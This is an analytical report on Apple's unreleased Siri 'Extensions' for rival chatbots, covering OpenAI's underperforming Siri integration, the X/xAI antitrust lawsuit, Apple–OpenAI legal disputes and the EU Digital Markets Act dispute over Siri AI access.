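Commission on subscriptions looks too small to be Apple's main reason for Extensions, though Apple would welcome it. Apple already earns commission when someone subscribes inside the ChatGPT or Claude app, so Extensions would add to that revenue only by bringing in extra subscriptions. Many of the keenest users may already pay on the web. To earn Apple the $1 billion a year it reportedly agreed to pay Google, Extensions would have to attract nearly 14 million new subscribers who each paid $20 a month through Apple for a full year.

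Apple could also charge chatbot companies for a good position in Siri, and the search ruling would allow Google to pay. But Bloomberg reported that companies could join without negotiating separate deals, so Apple doesn't seem to have been planning to auction places.

### Suppliers, customers and regulators

Apple may also want to depend less on a single supplier, but a menu of chatbots would do little to reduce its dependence on Google. If Google raised its price, Siri AI would still need a server model to plan tasks and search people's mail, and having Claude in the menu wouldn't provide one. Inference Providing, the other private interface that MacRumors reported in September, would help more because it lets another model take over that work. Apple could use it to switch suppliers or bargain with Google without giving customers a choice.

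Extensions would have made Apple less dependent on OpenAI. But by June 2026 Siri AI could answer most of the questions Apple had once needed ChatGPT for, so Apple had less need for a second outside chatbot.

The best-supported motive is to make the iPhone more attractive to people who use AI. In March, Bloomberg Law described the plan as "aimed at bolstering the iPhone as an AI platform" and as part of an attempt to recover from Apple's poor position in AI. Bloomberg didn't attribute this aim to a named executive, but its reporter had spoken to people with knowledge of the plan.

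Siri AI has gaps that other chatbots could fill. After a month with the test version, Viticci (2026) wrote in *Siri AI and Apple’s Trickle-Up Strategy* that Apple's models felt like those of two years earlier. In a review that The Next Web summarised, Gurman put Siri AI about six months behind the leading chatbots, though he found that it couldn't handle advanced research, programming or data analysis. Someone who needs help with a spreadsheet of lab results will therefore want another chatbot. If they could ask for it through Siri, they would have another reason to keep their iPhone and keep using Siri. Joswiak said that people already use Siri more than two billion times a day.

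The benefit to Apple is limited, because anyone can already install the Claude app on an iPhone. Viticci pointed out that only Siri can work across the whole iPhone, since neither OpenAI nor Anthropic controls an operating system. He expected this to make Siri AI a serious threat to ChatGPT among its free users. Fortune (2026) likewise described the new Siri app as a more direct competitor to ChatGPT and Claude. Apple would also give up part of this advantage by putting its competitors inside Siri. Apple gains less from opening Siri as Siri AI improves, so the case for Extensions may have been stronger in March than by September.

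Apple could cite Extensions to regulators as evidence that it lets competitors in. But Bloomberg traced the idea to the development of Apple Intelligence, before the current dispute with the EU over Siri AI, so regulators probably weren't the original reason. Extensions also might not satisfy them. According to Joswiak, the European Commission wants other assistants to have the same access to personal information on the phone as Siri AI, which is far more than letting Siri pass a question to Claude.

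### Why did Apple say nothing in June?

Apple hasn't explained why it left Extensions out of its June keynote. A few days later, The Next Web proposed three reasons: negotiations with the EU, a possible lawsuit by OpenAI, and a wish to let Siri AI stand on its own. The disputes with the EU and OpenAI are real, but The Next Web only inferred that they explain the omission.

#### The EU

Apple was telling European regulators that giving outside assistants deep access to the iPhone would be dangerous. Joswiak told EFTM that the Commission wanted broad access to people's information "without any guardrails". The Next Web thought Apple would have struggled to reconcile this position with inviting those same assistants into Siri.

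Apple's plan to open Siri to rival chatbots and its objection to giving outside assistants broader access are easier to reconcile than The Next Web suggests. In a handoff, a chatbot receives the user's question and anything the user attaches. The access Apple objects to would let an outside assistant search the user's messages and act in other apps. ChatGPT had been receiving handoffs since 2024, and Apple didn't treat that as a reason to give OpenAI access to users' mail.

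Even so, Apple's lawyers might have preferred to keep quiet, because regulators could have asked why a system that lets Claude into Siri couldn't let it do more. In pdfu's reminder demonstration, Siri acted on what Claude returned, so the distinction isn't perfectly clear. The EU explanation also fits what happened later, since the dispute outlasted the release of iOS 27 and Extensions still hasn't appeared. But it doesn't explain why Apple couldn't have announced Extensions for the US alone, given that Apple was already withholding Siri AI from iPhones in the EU.

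#### OpenAI

Bloomberg had reported that OpenAI was considering legal action over the ChatGPT partnership, including a notice accusing Apple of breach of contract. The Next Web argued that announcing Extensions then would have made the dispute worse, because ChatGPT would no longer have been the only outside chatbot in Siri.

Apple doesn't seem to have tried very hard to avoid annoying OpenAI, though. At the same conference it introduced Siri AI, which does much of what Siri had relied on ChatGPT for and no longer suggests ChatGPT for difficult questions. That could be worse for OpenAI than being listed alongside Claude in a menu. The Next Web itself noted that a menu might make ChatGPT easier to find.

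Gurman also reported that Apple had discussed entitlements for the new system with OpenAI. This makes the quarrel a less convincing reason for secrecy, since OpenAI already knew about the plan. A public announcement might still have mattered to the lawyers, particularly if the two companies were trying to settle. OpenAI's contract isn't public, so it's unclear whether OpenAI had any right to be the only chatbot in Siri.

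#### Siri AI on its own

Apple had promised a better Siri in 2024 and failed to deliver it. The June keynote was its chance to show that it had finally succeeded, and a menu of other companies' chatbots might have suggested that Siri AI wasn't good enough. Apple executives' remarks support The Next Web's third explanation best, although none of the remarks below is about Extensions.

Joswiak told EFTM that Apple postponed the personalised Siri because the earlier version "just wasn't hitting our quality bar", and that he would make the same decision "again and again and again". He also said it was important to show real demonstrations, with a person and a phone side by side on screen. Apple seems to have learned from the criticism of its 2024 concept video.

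The executives also contrasted Siri with chatbots. At a press session reported in Tom's Guide's *Apple's Craig Federighi on Siri AI* (2026), Federighi called Siri "an integral but conversational tool" rather than a separate place to "go and chitchat". Mike Rockwell, who leads Siri engineering, said that people wouldn't be shown adverts for Thai food just because Siri had learned they liked it. In another interview, described in MacRumors' *Apple's Craig Federighi* (2026), Federighi ruled out Siri as an AI girlfriend or boyfriend and said many existing chatbots were focused on engagement. It would have been awkward to say this and then invite the audience to add those chatbots to Siri.

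ChatGPT did stay in the Siri app that Mendes described, but Apple left it out of the press release on Siri AI. Apple seems to have cared more about what it presented than about what the software included.

This explanation fits June better than the months since. By the end of October, Apple had released Siri AI and extended it to more languages, so it could have introduced Extensions then without spoiling the launch. Apple may still want more time, as Siri AI remains a beta. Gurman's review of the first test version described slow responses, cancelled queries and misunderstood requests, and Apple might not want customers to switch to Claude before it has fixed these problems.

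#### Unfinished work

Extensions may simply not have been ready. Gurman reported that Apple had built the settings panel and the App Store section, but chatbot companies still had to adapt their apps, and Apple still had to settle the terms on access, data and mistakes.

After what happened in 2024, Apple had good reason not to announce a feature that depended on other companies' work. Unfinished work would also explain why Extensions was still missing in the autumn, even if Apple hadn't planned a long silence.

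No source has confirmed this explanation either, but it fits with Gurman's later reporting. In early December 2026, more than eight months after his first article on Extensions, he reported that Apple had discussed a store for AI agents. If that store is a new version of Extensions, Apple may still be deciding whether outside chatbots should only answer questions or also do things for the user.

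## Was ChatGPT's place in Siri exclusive, and did it help OpenAI?

ChatGPT has been the only outside chatbot in Siri since December 2024, but OpenAI's contract apparently never required Apple to exclude others. OpenAI said so in a court filing while defending a lawsuit by two of Elon Musk's companies. In the filing, which became public on 23 September 2026, OpenAI also says that the integration did far worse than the company had expected, but the public version omits the most important figures.

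### Two meanings of "exclusive"

A café may sell only one brand of cola because the owner never ordered another, or because a contract forbids it. Customers have the same choice either way, but without the contract the owner can add a second brand next week.

ChatGPT's place in Siri has been exclusive in practice, but the contract does not seem to have required it. OpenAI asked for two years of exclusivity and Apple refused, according to MacDailyNews' *OpenAI says Apple’s ChatGPT integration 'dramatically underperformed'* (2026), which summarises a Financial Times report on the filing. InternetUA's *OpenAI визнала слабкий попит на ChatGPT в інтеграції із Siri* (2026) adds that the contract allowed Apple to integrate other products with similar functions.

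The contract isn't public, so this is OpenAI's account of it. OpenAI benefits from saying the deal wasn't exclusive, because Musk's companies accuse it of shutting out competitors. But it also had to admit that it had wanted exclusivity, and that awkward admission makes its account more believable.

Apple's behaviour is also consistent with a non-exclusive deal. In 2024 it said it was working on adding other chatbots, and according to InternetUA, it said publicly that users would eventually have access to several models. Apple is unlikely to have announced this if it had just signed a contract that ruled it out. In court, Apple argued that it might also work with OpenAI's rivals in future, according to Analytics Insight's *Judge Calls Out Apple & OpenAI, Orders Lawsuit to Stay in Texas*.

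In June 2026, before the filing became public, The Next Web wrote that Extensions would end "the exclusive position OpenAI believed it was paying for". OpenAI may have hoped to remain Siri's only chatbot partner for a long time, but if Apple had turned down its request, OpenAI can't have believed the contract guaranteed this.

The two years of exclusivity OpenAI wanted would have ended on 10 June 2026 if counted from the deal's announcement, two days after Apple presented Siri AI, or would end on 11 December if counted from the launch. The reports don't say which date OpenAI had in mind.

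Apple's agreement with Google didn't put the Gemini chatbot next to ChatGPT, though MacDailyNews mentions the agreement right after Apple's refusal, as if Apple had used its freedom to add a competitor.

### What Musk's companies claim

On 25 August 2025, X Corp. and xAI sued Apple and OpenAI in a federal court in Fort Worth, Texas. X Corp. runs the social network X, and xAI makes Grok, a chatbot that competes with ChatGPT. xAI has since become part of Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX, so the press now usually calls the plaintiff SpaceXAI.

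In X Corp. and xAI's *Complaint* (2025), the companies describe an "exclusive arrangement" that has made ChatGPT the only chatbot integrated into the iPhone. They argue that this harms competition in four steps:

1. People who want a chatbot for tasks built into the iPhone have to use ChatGPT, even if they would prefer Grok.
2. ChatGPT therefore receives billions of requests from iPhones that its competitors never see.
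3. Chatbot companies use requests to improve their models. Better models attract more users, who send more requests, so ChatGPT pulls further ahead.
4. Without enough users, Grok can't help X and xAI build a "super app", which would combine messaging, payments, shopping and entertainment. People who relied on such an app could switch to a cheaper phone more easily, so Apple also benefits from holding Grok back.

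The fourth step is meant to explain why Apple would take part. The companies put Apple's share of the smartphone market at 65% and OpenAI's share of the chatbot market at 80% or more, while Grok had only a few percent. They also accused Apple of pushing rival chatbots down its App Store rankings and taking too long to review their apps. They asked for billions of dollars in damages and a court order to stop the conduct.

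The case rests mainly on the Sherman Act, according to JURIST's *X targets Apple and OpenAI in antitrust lawsuit*. The act prohibits attempts to monopolise a market and agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A contract can violate the act without a clause banning competitors, because US courts can also consider an agreement's practical effects. Apple's refusal to promise exclusivity therefore weakens the case, but doesn't end it.

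The complaint also quotes an OpenAI strategy document: "Users should be able to pick their AI assistant." The quote is embarrassing for OpenAI, but it doesn't show that OpenAI prevented Apple from offering a choice.

The complaint overstates the lack of choice. An iPhone owner who preferred Grok could install its app and use it for most of what ChatGPT did through Siri. ChatGPT still had the advantage of being built in, which can matter a great deal.

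Apple's privacy terms also limit how far the claim about training applies. Under those terms, only requests from people who had signed in to ChatGPT and hadn't turned off training could improve it in the way the complaint describes. OpenAI might still learn something from the number of requests, but much less than from their content.

The argument about super apps requires the most guesswork. A court would have to accept that Grok would have gained many more users through Siri, that X and xAI would have built a super app on that success, and that the app would have led people to give up their iPhones.

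### How Apple and OpenAI defended themselves

Apple and OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case around 30 September and 1 October 2025. Ars Technica's *OpenAI mocks Musk’s math in suit over iPhone/ChatGPT integration* (2025) reported on their motions and noted that ChatGPT was built into only a "handful" of iPhone features. It also traced the lawsuit to Musk's anger that Apple had never put Grok on its "Must Have" list of apps, where ChatGPT often appeared.

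Apple and OpenAI argued that their deal was not exclusive, that people could use other chatbots through apps and browsers, and that Apple was entitled to start with one partner, according to Particle.news' *Judge Lets Musk’s X/xAI Antitrust Case Against Apple and OpenAI Proceed*. Apple called the alleged harm "speculation on top of speculation", Analytics Insight reported. OpenAI accused Musk of "lawfare", or using lawsuits as a weapon, according to Law360's *X Corp. et al v. Apple Inc. et al*. Musk's companies were also suing OpenAI in California.

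These defences work better against the claim about Siri than against the one about the App Store. If Apple did push Grok down the rankings or delay its updates, the fact that people could still download it would be a weaker defence.

### What the court has decided

Judge Mark Pittman has made several rulings, but hasn't decided whether the arrangement broke the law. Law360 lists most of the earlier ones:

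- **16 October 2025:** Pittman kept the case in Fort Worth. He told the companies that they should move their headquarters there if they liked its courts so much.
- **13 November 2025:** He refused to dismiss the case. His order was brief and wasn't a judgment on the merits, according to CTV News' *Apple and OpenAI must face X Corp's lawsuit for now*.
- **January 2026:** The court refused to make OpenAI hand over its source code.
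- **13 May 2026:** X could not make Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, a custodian, meaning someone whose files and messages a company must search for evidence. It could choose Apple's head of software instead.
- **14 September 2026:** Pittman dismissed the claims against Apple, at the request of Musk's companies. The claims against OpenAI remained.

MLex's *Apple, OpenAI fail to get X Corp.’s US antitrust case dismissed* (2025) reports that Judge Pittman refused to dismiss the case in November because he thought the issues were better suited to summary judgment. Summary judgment is a decision without a trial, which a judge can make once the parties have gathered their evidence if no important fact is still in dispute. In November, Pittman had only the parties' arguments to go on, so the ruling does not show that he found the claims convincing.

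The dismissal in September followed a settlement. Katz (2026) reported in *Elon Musk’s X, SpaceXAI Resolve Apple Antitrust Claims* that Musk's companies had given up their claims against Apple "with prejudice", which means they can't bring the same claims again. The companies didn't disclose what, if anything, Apple had given in return.

The next day, OpenAI filed an emergency motion to see the settlement, arguing that the terms might undermine the remaining claims against OpenAI, according to Law360's *OpenAI Wants To See Details Of SpaceXAI's Deal With Apple*. If Apple had promised to let Grok into Siri, OpenAI could have used that promise to show that its own contract had never kept Grok out.

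Pittman ordered the parties to show him the settlement in private, according to Law360's *SpaceXAI, Apple Must Show Texas Judge Antitrust Deal Terms*. The court then decided that OpenAI couldn't see it because it wasn't relevant to the case against OpenAI, according to Law360's *OpenAI Can't See SpaceXAI, Apple Antitrust Settlement Terms*. A promise to add Grok would probably have been relevant, so the ruling suggests, but doesn't prove, that the settlement doesn't include one. Grok could still join Extensions on the same terms as other chatbots if Apple ever releases the feature.

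OpenAI is now defending the case alone. *OpenAI says Apple Intelligence users showed little interest in ChatGPT integration* (Mendes, 2026) reports that the company has asked the court to rule before trial. No ruling seems to have been reported by early December. If Pittman grants the request in full, the case ends unless Musk's companies appeal. If he doesn't, a jury may have to decide whether the arrangement, which OpenAI calls a disappointment, gave it an unfair advantage.

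### What OpenAI expected from Siri

Bloomberg reported in May 2026 that OpenAI was considering legal action. The aim was to change or end the partnership, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI Wants to Break Up With Apple Over Unfruitful Siri Integration*. The Next Web reported that OpenAI had expected the deal to bring in billions of dollars from subscriptions.

To earn even $1 billion from people paying $20 a month, OpenAI would have needed about 4.2 million subscribers for a full year, or nearly 6 million if they all paid through Apple, which keeps 30% in the first year. Only people who wouldn't have subscribed otherwise would count, because someone who already paid for ChatGPT and then connected the account to Siri would bring OpenAI no extra money.

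OpenAI's filing gives a fuller account, which 凤凰网's *关系是这样破裂的？* (2026) summarises from the Financial Times:

- **When it made the deal in 2024,** OpenAI expected a "halo effect" from Apple's promotion and brand. It also hoped that people who used Apple Intelligence would become subscribers.
- **In January 2025,** a month after the launch, the integration seemed to be off to a slow start. OpenAI cut its forecast for weekly active users, the people who use the service at least once a week.
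- **By the summer of 2025,** OpenAI says, it was clear that the integration was performing far below expectations.

OpenAI's executives also worried that Apple would want to move quickly to another AI partner, costing OpenAI its head start with Apple's customers. Apple did partner with Google, but by then Siri had been sending people to ChatGPT for more than a year.

The filing doesn't show how far the results fell below expectations because the key figures are blacked out, as Homola (2026) reports in *Propadák jako alibi?*. Passages about talks between Apple and OpenAI in March 2026 are also missing, according to InternetUA. Bloomberg first reported on Extensions that month, so the talks may have been about the plan to admit other chatbots, but this can't be determined from the public text.

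### Why so few people used it

One of OpenAI's explanations, given in the filing, is that ChatGPT was off by default and took several steps to turn on. MacDailyNews says many users never bothered with the setup. Someone with a new iPhone could ask Siri dozens of questions without learning that ChatGPT was available.

In May, OpenAI also complained that people had to ask for ChatGPT by name and that its answers appeared in small windows, according to The Next Web. The first complaint was exaggerated at the time, because the older Siri also suggested ChatGPT without being asked, but it became accurate with Siri AI.

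OpenAI gave another reason in the filing, that Apple Intelligence "saw minimal usage" (quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI admits ChatGPT in Siri was ‘dramatically underperforming’*). If so, better placement in the settings wouldn't have helped ChatGPT much, because few people were using the features that led to it.

The explanations have different remedies. If only five in a hundred people with Apple Intelligence on their phones turned on ChatGPT, but those five used it every day, OpenAI would have reason to blame the setup process. If sixty turned it on and hardly ever used it, the problem would be something else, perhaps the small windows or how seldom people wanted a chatbot's answer from Siri. The blacked-out figures might show which case is closer to what happened.

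Other reasons have less to do with Apple's design. People who liked ChatGPT could already use its own app, which had more features and kept their conversations together. ChatGPT was also free through Siri and didn't require an account, which made it easier to try but gave people little reason to subscribe. OpenAI might therefore have had trouble making money even from heavy use.

Apple also had good reasons for some of the friction. If it had turned ChatGPT on by default, Siri would have offered to send people's requests to another company before they had shown any interest in it. Apple could hardly have done that while advertising privacy, though it could have made the setup shorter.

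### How much weight OpenAI's account can bear

The title of Homola's article asks whether the flop is an alibi. OpenAI has an interest in calling the integration a failure, because its opponents say requests from iPhones gave it an unfair advantage. If hardly anyone used ChatGPT through Siri, the advantage was small. If OpenAI ever made a claim against Apple over the contract, it might also want to show that it lost money.

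There are still reasons to believe the general point. OpenAI's lawyers can't invent facts in a court filing, and Musk's companies can check their statements against the documents they have obtained. The most useful detail is the forecast cut, which OpenAI dates to January 2025, seven months before the lawsuit, so it can't have lowered the forecast to help its defence. Bloomberg's report in May also described OpenAI as disappointed, although its sources may have included people who wanted to put pressure on Apple.

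The size of the failure is harder to judge, because "dramatically underperforming" compares the results with OpenAI's hopes, which were high. Suppose, hypothetically, that OpenAI had expected 50 million extra weekly users and got 5 million. It would be disappointed, but Grok's makers would have been delighted to have those 5 million. Musk's companies could therefore accept everything OpenAI says about its forecasts and still argue that the arrangement hurt them.

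The account also ends in the summer of 2025, so it doesn't cover the following year, when people bought more phones that could run Apple Intelligence, or the period since Apple released Siri AI. Use of ChatGPT through Siri has probably fallen since then, but neither company has published figures.

OpenAI also argues, according to 凤凰网, that its market share was falling while ChatGPT was in Siri because Google, Anthropic, Meta and Grok were winning users. A falling share is good evidence that the integration didn't let OpenAI take over the market, but weaker evidence that it had no effect, because the share might have fallen faster without it. Low use is a better argument, but it depends on figures that aren't public.

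Apple doesn't seem to have replied publicly to OpenAI's description of the results. It had left the case nine days before the filing became public, so it no longer needed to answer in court. In its earlier arguments, Apple was responding to Musk's companies and didn't address OpenAI's complaints about the setup process. Apple might say that it promised OpenAI a place in Siri, not a certain number of users, but without the contract it's impossible to know whether it promised more.

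### Apple's lawsuit against OpenAI

Apple sued OpenAI over hardware on 10 July 2026. Law360's *Apple Sues OpenAI Over Alleged Trade Secret Theft* reported that the other defendants were io Products, a hardware start-up that OpenAI had acquired, and two former Apple employees. Apple accuses the defendants of a coordinated scheme to take its confidential information and speed up OpenAI's move into consumer devices. Apple alleges in its 41-page complaint that OpenAI used the information to "jumpstart its hardware efforts" (Zimmermann, 2026, *Apple sues OpenAI over 'pervasive' theft of trade secrets*).

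OpenAI made a similar accusation in October. It told the court in California that a former OpenAI employee had taken confidential files about an unreleased AI product and given the information to Apple. It asked for time to investigate and perhaps file counterclaims, as Law360's *OpenAI Tells Court Ex-Worker Took Confidential Files To Apple* reported. Those counterclaims seem to concern the files.

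Neither accusation concerns whether Apple promoted ChatGPT properly or had the right to add Claude. The two disputes are easy to confuse because they involve the same companies and arose within two months of each other. The trade-secret case may make it harder for Apple and OpenAI to agree on anything else, including the terms on which ChatGPT would join Extensions, but a ruling in it wouldn't decide which chatbots can appear in Siri.

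OpenAI doesn't appear to have sued Apple over the Siri agreement. In late September, AppleInsider's *ChatGPT as an extension in Siri dramatically underperformed, says OpenAI* (2026) still described a lawsuit as something OpenAI had considered, and treated the filing in Musk's case as the first time OpenAI's complaints had been "put to paper". It is also not known whether OpenAI sent the notice of breach that Bloomberg had reported as an option.

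If OpenAI sues, it will need an argument other than the loss of exclusivity, which by its own account it asked for and didn't get. It would have to show that Apple broke some other promise, perhaps about how prominently ChatGPT would appear or how much Apple would promote it.

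## Must Apple open Siri to rivals by law?

If Apple releases Siri AI on the iPhone in the EU, the Digital Markets Act (DMA) will probably oblige it to give rival assistants much the same access to the phone as Siri AI has. The law doesn't oblige Apple to release Siri AI, and as of early December 2026 the company was still withholding it from iPhones and iPads in the EU. A menu of chatbots inside Siri would give rivals only a small part of the access in dispute. No US court has ordered Apple to open Siri. Under a comparable law in Japan, Apple has made a narrower change, to the iPhone's side button.

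### What the Digital Markets Act requires

The DMA, formally Regulation (EU) 2022/1925, applies to companies that the European Commission has designated as gatekeepers. These companies run platforms that other businesses depend on to reach customers in the EU. The Commission designates each company for particular services, which for Apple are the App Store, the Safari browser, iOS and iPadOS, according to its *EU Citizens Q&A*. The Commission decided against adding iMessage after Apple submitted evidence about its position in the market.

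The Mac and Vision Pro operating systems aren't on the list, so Apple can offer Siri AI on both devices in the EU without opening them to rivals (Lefebvre, 2026, *Siri AI en Europe*). EU users can't get Siri AI on the Apple Watch because the watch needs a paired iPhone with Siri AI.

Siri isn't on the list either, but the obligation still applies to Apple. Under Article 6(7), if one of Apple's own services uses a feature that iOS controls, Apple must give competitors "effective interoperability" with the same feature, free of charge, so that their products can work with the iPhone as well as Apple's do. Siri AI can find a restaurant in the user's messages because iOS lets it search them, so another company could claim the same access for its assistant.

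In *Artificial-intelligence competition in Europe*, a paper for the Brussels think tank Bruegel, Scott Morton (2026) argues that Google's help in building the models behind Siri AI makes no difference. Apple still runs the operating system and decides how the parts fit together.

Article 6(7) has an exception. A gatekeeper may take "strictly necessary and proportionate measures" to protect the integrity of its operating system, and it has to justify them. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026), a legal blog post, shows how narrowly the Commission has read this. In an earlier decision about Apple, the Commission said that lawmakers had considered cybersecurity and data protection as grounds for an exception and rejected them in favour of integrity alone. It added that Apple couldn't restrict other companies merely because it didn't trust them. On this reading, Apple could more easily refuse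 access that might damage iOS than access that might expose somebody's emails. (The maker of a rival assistant would still have to obey the EU's separate data-protection law.)

The Commission can fine a gatekeeper up to 10% of its worldwide annual turnover, or 20% for repeated infringements. For Apple, 10% would be more than $40 billion. Actual fines have been much smaller. In April 2025 the Commission fined Apple €500 million for restricting what app developers could tell customers about cheaper offers elsewhere.

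### What the Commission has required of Google

The Commission hasn't published a list of the iPhone features that Apple would have to share with rival assistants. It has published one for Google's Android. On 16 July 2026 it adopted binding measures meant to let other companies' AI services compete with Gemini on equal terms, as the European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026) announced. They cover four stages of using an assistant:

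- **Calling it.** On Android, holding the home button brings up Google's own tools, and only Google's wake phrase, "Hey Google", can use the low-power chip that listens all the time. Rivals must get both abilities.
- **Giving it context.** Rivals must be able to see what is on the screen when the user calls them, and to search data that apps store on the phone.
- **Letting it act.** They must be able to carry out tasks in other apps and change the phone's settings.
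- **Running it.** They must be able to use the AI models built into the phone, install their own, and keep working in the background.

Most of these measures apply from August 2027, but Google has until August 2028 for the wake phrase. The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* counts 11 features, while Wolters Kluwer counts 12.

The final version gives Google more control than the Commission's April draft did. Google can require a rival to pass certification before using five of the features, including searching the data that apps store and operating other apps. The criteria must be objective and the same for everyone, and can include whether the developer has protected its assistant against attacks. Google can also suspend a certified assistant if it has consistent evidence that the assistant could cause users serious and immediate harm.

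Wolters Kluwer finds this hard to reconcile with the earlier Apple decision, in which the Commission refused to let a gatekeeper choose who benefits. Its preferred explanation is that the Commission thinks software that acts for the user is riskier than headphones. Apple has been making a similar argument about Siri AI. The measures bind only Google, but Apple could reasonably ask for similar safeguards.

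### Why Apple is withholding Siri AI

In its 8 June statement, Apple said that regulators' "extreme interpretation" of the DMA would force it to give any assistant direct access to private data and control over other apps as soon as Siri AI launched in the EU. An outside assistant could then read and send messages, make purchases and open files. Apple warned that attackers could hijack such an assistant to steal passwords or photos.

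Apple's Greg Joswiak made the same case in an interview with the French site Numerama, quoted in Pixel Envy's *Siri A.I. Will Not Be Available on E.U. iPhones and iPads*. He said another company with the same access as Siri AI could read all of someone's messages or delete their photos without their knowledge or consent. Apple also suggested that advertisers would try to get the data.

The Commission, however, says that nothing in the DMA stops Apple from releasing Siri AI, and that rivals would get equivalent access only with the user's consent. Joswiak's example of a company acting without consent therefore doesn't match what the Commission says it is asking for. Instructions hidden in emails would still be a risk even with consent.

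Pixel Envy argues that Apple's decision to offer Siri AI on European Macs weakens the company's argument. Mac users can already install AI assistants, which also carry security risks, and apps have more freedom on a Mac than on an iPhone. This is a fair point about whether people can cope with such risks. But Apple doesn't have to give outsiders the same access as Siri AI on the Mac, so releasing it there doesn't contradict Apple's objection.

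Scott Morton goes further and says the facts demolish Apple's privacy argument. She argues that users would be asking for an assistant that reads their email, that Apple could set standards for the companies involved, and that it has already let Google provide AI services to iPhone owners. The Google example is weak, because Apple designed its servers so that Google can't see what people ask Siri AI. Her point about standards looks stronger since July, when the Commission let Google set such standards.

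### The Trusted System Agent

Apple proposed a compromise called the Trusted System Agent, a layer of software between the user's data and other companies' assistants. Apple said this layer would let those assistants safely use the same features as Siri AI. According to Bloomberg's *Apple Delays Siri AI in EU, Says Regulators Won’t Engage* (2026), the proposal was specific to the EU and protected privacy by limiting the data assistants could access.

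Apple hasn't published a technical description, so how this would work in practice is partly guesswork. Suppose someone asked Claude when their sister's flight would land:

1. Claude would ask the agent for the flight's details.
2. The agent would search the user's mail on the phone.
3. It would give Claude the flight number and date, but not the rest of the mailbox.
4. Claude would look up the arrival time and answer.

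If the user then wanted Claude to text the sister, the agent could ask for confirmation and send the message itself. Claude would have used the user's mail and the Messages app without direct access to either.

This works well when the answer is a single fact. If the user wants a summary of all the sister's emails about the trip, Claude needs their text. Apple's agent would also have to decide which emails were relevant, and if it missed one, Claude's summary would be incomplete however good its model was. Rivals might then complain of unequal access, particularly if Siri AI could search the mailbox directly.

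The Commission publicly objected mainly to the timing. Apple wanted to launch Siri AI in the EU and introduce the agent gradually over the following 18 months. Apple called this a rollout, while the Commission called it a request for an exemption of at least 18 months. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, said no other AI agent would have had an equal chance of being chosen by iPhone users. The Commission also argued that an exemption would be illegal and could strengthen Apple's position in a new market before competitors could enter it.

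The Commission also says that Apple never gave it a concrete proposal that would comply with the law. Politis' *Apple-EU Clash Deepens Over New AI-Powered Siri*, summarising a Financial Times report, reports that Apple proposed the agent in November 2025 but hadn't built it, and wanted the regulators' approval before starting. A Commission official said Apple had explained little beyond the basic concept. Apple also told Numerama that none of its engineers were working on opening Siri AI to competitors.

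Apple had an understandable reason to wait, since the Commission might have rejected the finished software. But until Apple worked out its idea in detail, the Commission couldn't easily judge whether rivals would get equal access.

Google's deadlines give Apple some grounds for complaint. Gemini keeps its advantages on Android until at least August 2027, more than a year after the Commission's decision, and Google can take another year for the wake phrase. Apple's 18 months, counted from the release of iOS 27, would have ended in March 2028. But Google must provide a fixed list of features by set dates. The Commission also wanted to stop Apple from launching a new product with a head start over its rivals.

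### The dispute since June

Both sides soon softened their tone. Tim Cook, Apple's outgoing chief executive, spoke to the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, at the end of June. *EU says it held 'constructive' talks with Apple CEO Cook* (Reuters, 1 July) reported that a Commission spokesperson had confirmed the call. Cook and Virkkunen discussed how Apple could launch Siri AI without risking fines, according to the Financial Times report that Gruber (2026) quotes. Neither side announced an agreement.

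Politics may make a settlement harder. When reporters asked about the dispute, a White House official pointed them to a February 2025 memorandum in which President Trump told officials to consider tariffs in response to fines on American companies. The Commission says it doesn't link the DMA to trade policy.

According to *Siri AI noch mindestens fünf Monate nicht in Europa* (van Genabith, 2026), Gurman wrote on 4 October that the delay would last about five more months at best. That would mean a launch around March 2027 at the earliest. Gurman also suspected that Apple was counting on frustrated customers to pressure the Commission. Apple hasn't confirmed his assessment.

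Some evidence supports his suspicion. The Financial Times reported a fierce public backlash against the Commission over the missing features. Apple had also been trying to change the law before it proposed the Trusted System Agent. In its response to an official review of the DMA, Apple (2025) called for the law to be repealed. If the EU kept it, Apple wanted an independent agency to enforce it and to consult the EU's data-protection and cybersecurity bodies. None of this shows that Apple's security concerns are insincere, since Apple may believe the rule is dangerous and also find it commercially inconvenient.

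By early December Apple still hadn't announced a breakthrough or a release date for iPhones in the EU.

The restriction also affects European developers who sell apps elsewhere, because Apple doesn't let them test Siri AI features on an iPhone or iPad in the EU. One of them, Noel133708, asked for an approved way to test them in a post on Apple's developer forum, *Supported end-to-end testing route for EU-based developers targeting Siri AI*. An Apple engineer replied with a link to the form for requesting interoperability with iOS under EU rules. Companies normally use that form to ask for access to an iPhone feature, so it seems an odd way to request a test phone.

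The Commission could open a formal case to specify what Apple must share, as it did with Google, and would then have six months to decide. Its two earlier cases of this kind against Apple covered connected devices, such as watches and headphones, and Apple's handling of interoperability requests. Neither specified what an AI assistant should be able to do on an iPhone.

### Would Extensions satisfy the law?

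According to Bloomberg, Extensions would let Siri pass a question to a chatbot such as Claude. Article 6(7) instead concerns whether Claude can use the iPhone's features as Siri does. The table compares Extensions with Apple's public objections and with what the Commission has required of Google.

| What a rival assistant could do | Would Extensions allow it? | Has Apple objected in the Siri AI dispute? | Has the Commission required it on Android? |
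|---|---|---|---|
| Answer a question passed on by Siri | Yes | No; ChatGPT already does this | No; the measures are about access to Android itself |
| Open when the user holds a button | No; the user goes through Siri | Its June statement doesn't mention this | Yes, for the home button |
| Listen for its own wake word | No | Its June statement doesn't mention this | Yes, by August 2028 |
| See what is on the screen | Not known; ChatGPT gets a screenshot or file only if the user agrees | Yes, as part of access to private data | Yes |
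| Search the user's messages and other data | Not reported | Yes | Yes, but Google may require certification for central access to app data |
| Act in other apps | Not reported; pdfu's Claude demonstration created a reminder through Siri | Yes | Yes, but Google may require certification |

The public argument over Siri AI is therefore mostly about the last three rows. Apple might find a different button or wake word easier to accept, since neither has to expose the user's messages, but the Commission would probably expect those as well. Extensions covers only the first row, which neither side seems to dispute.

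Apple might not need Extensions to comply. The Commission hasn't designated Siri as a platform of its own, so Article 6(7) requires Apple to open iOS to rivals, but not Siri's menu. If Claude could open from the side button, search the user's mail with permission and act in other apps, Apple could meet its obligations without putting Claude inside Siri. Adding rival chatbots to Siri could still leave Apple in breach if only Siri AI had the deeper access.

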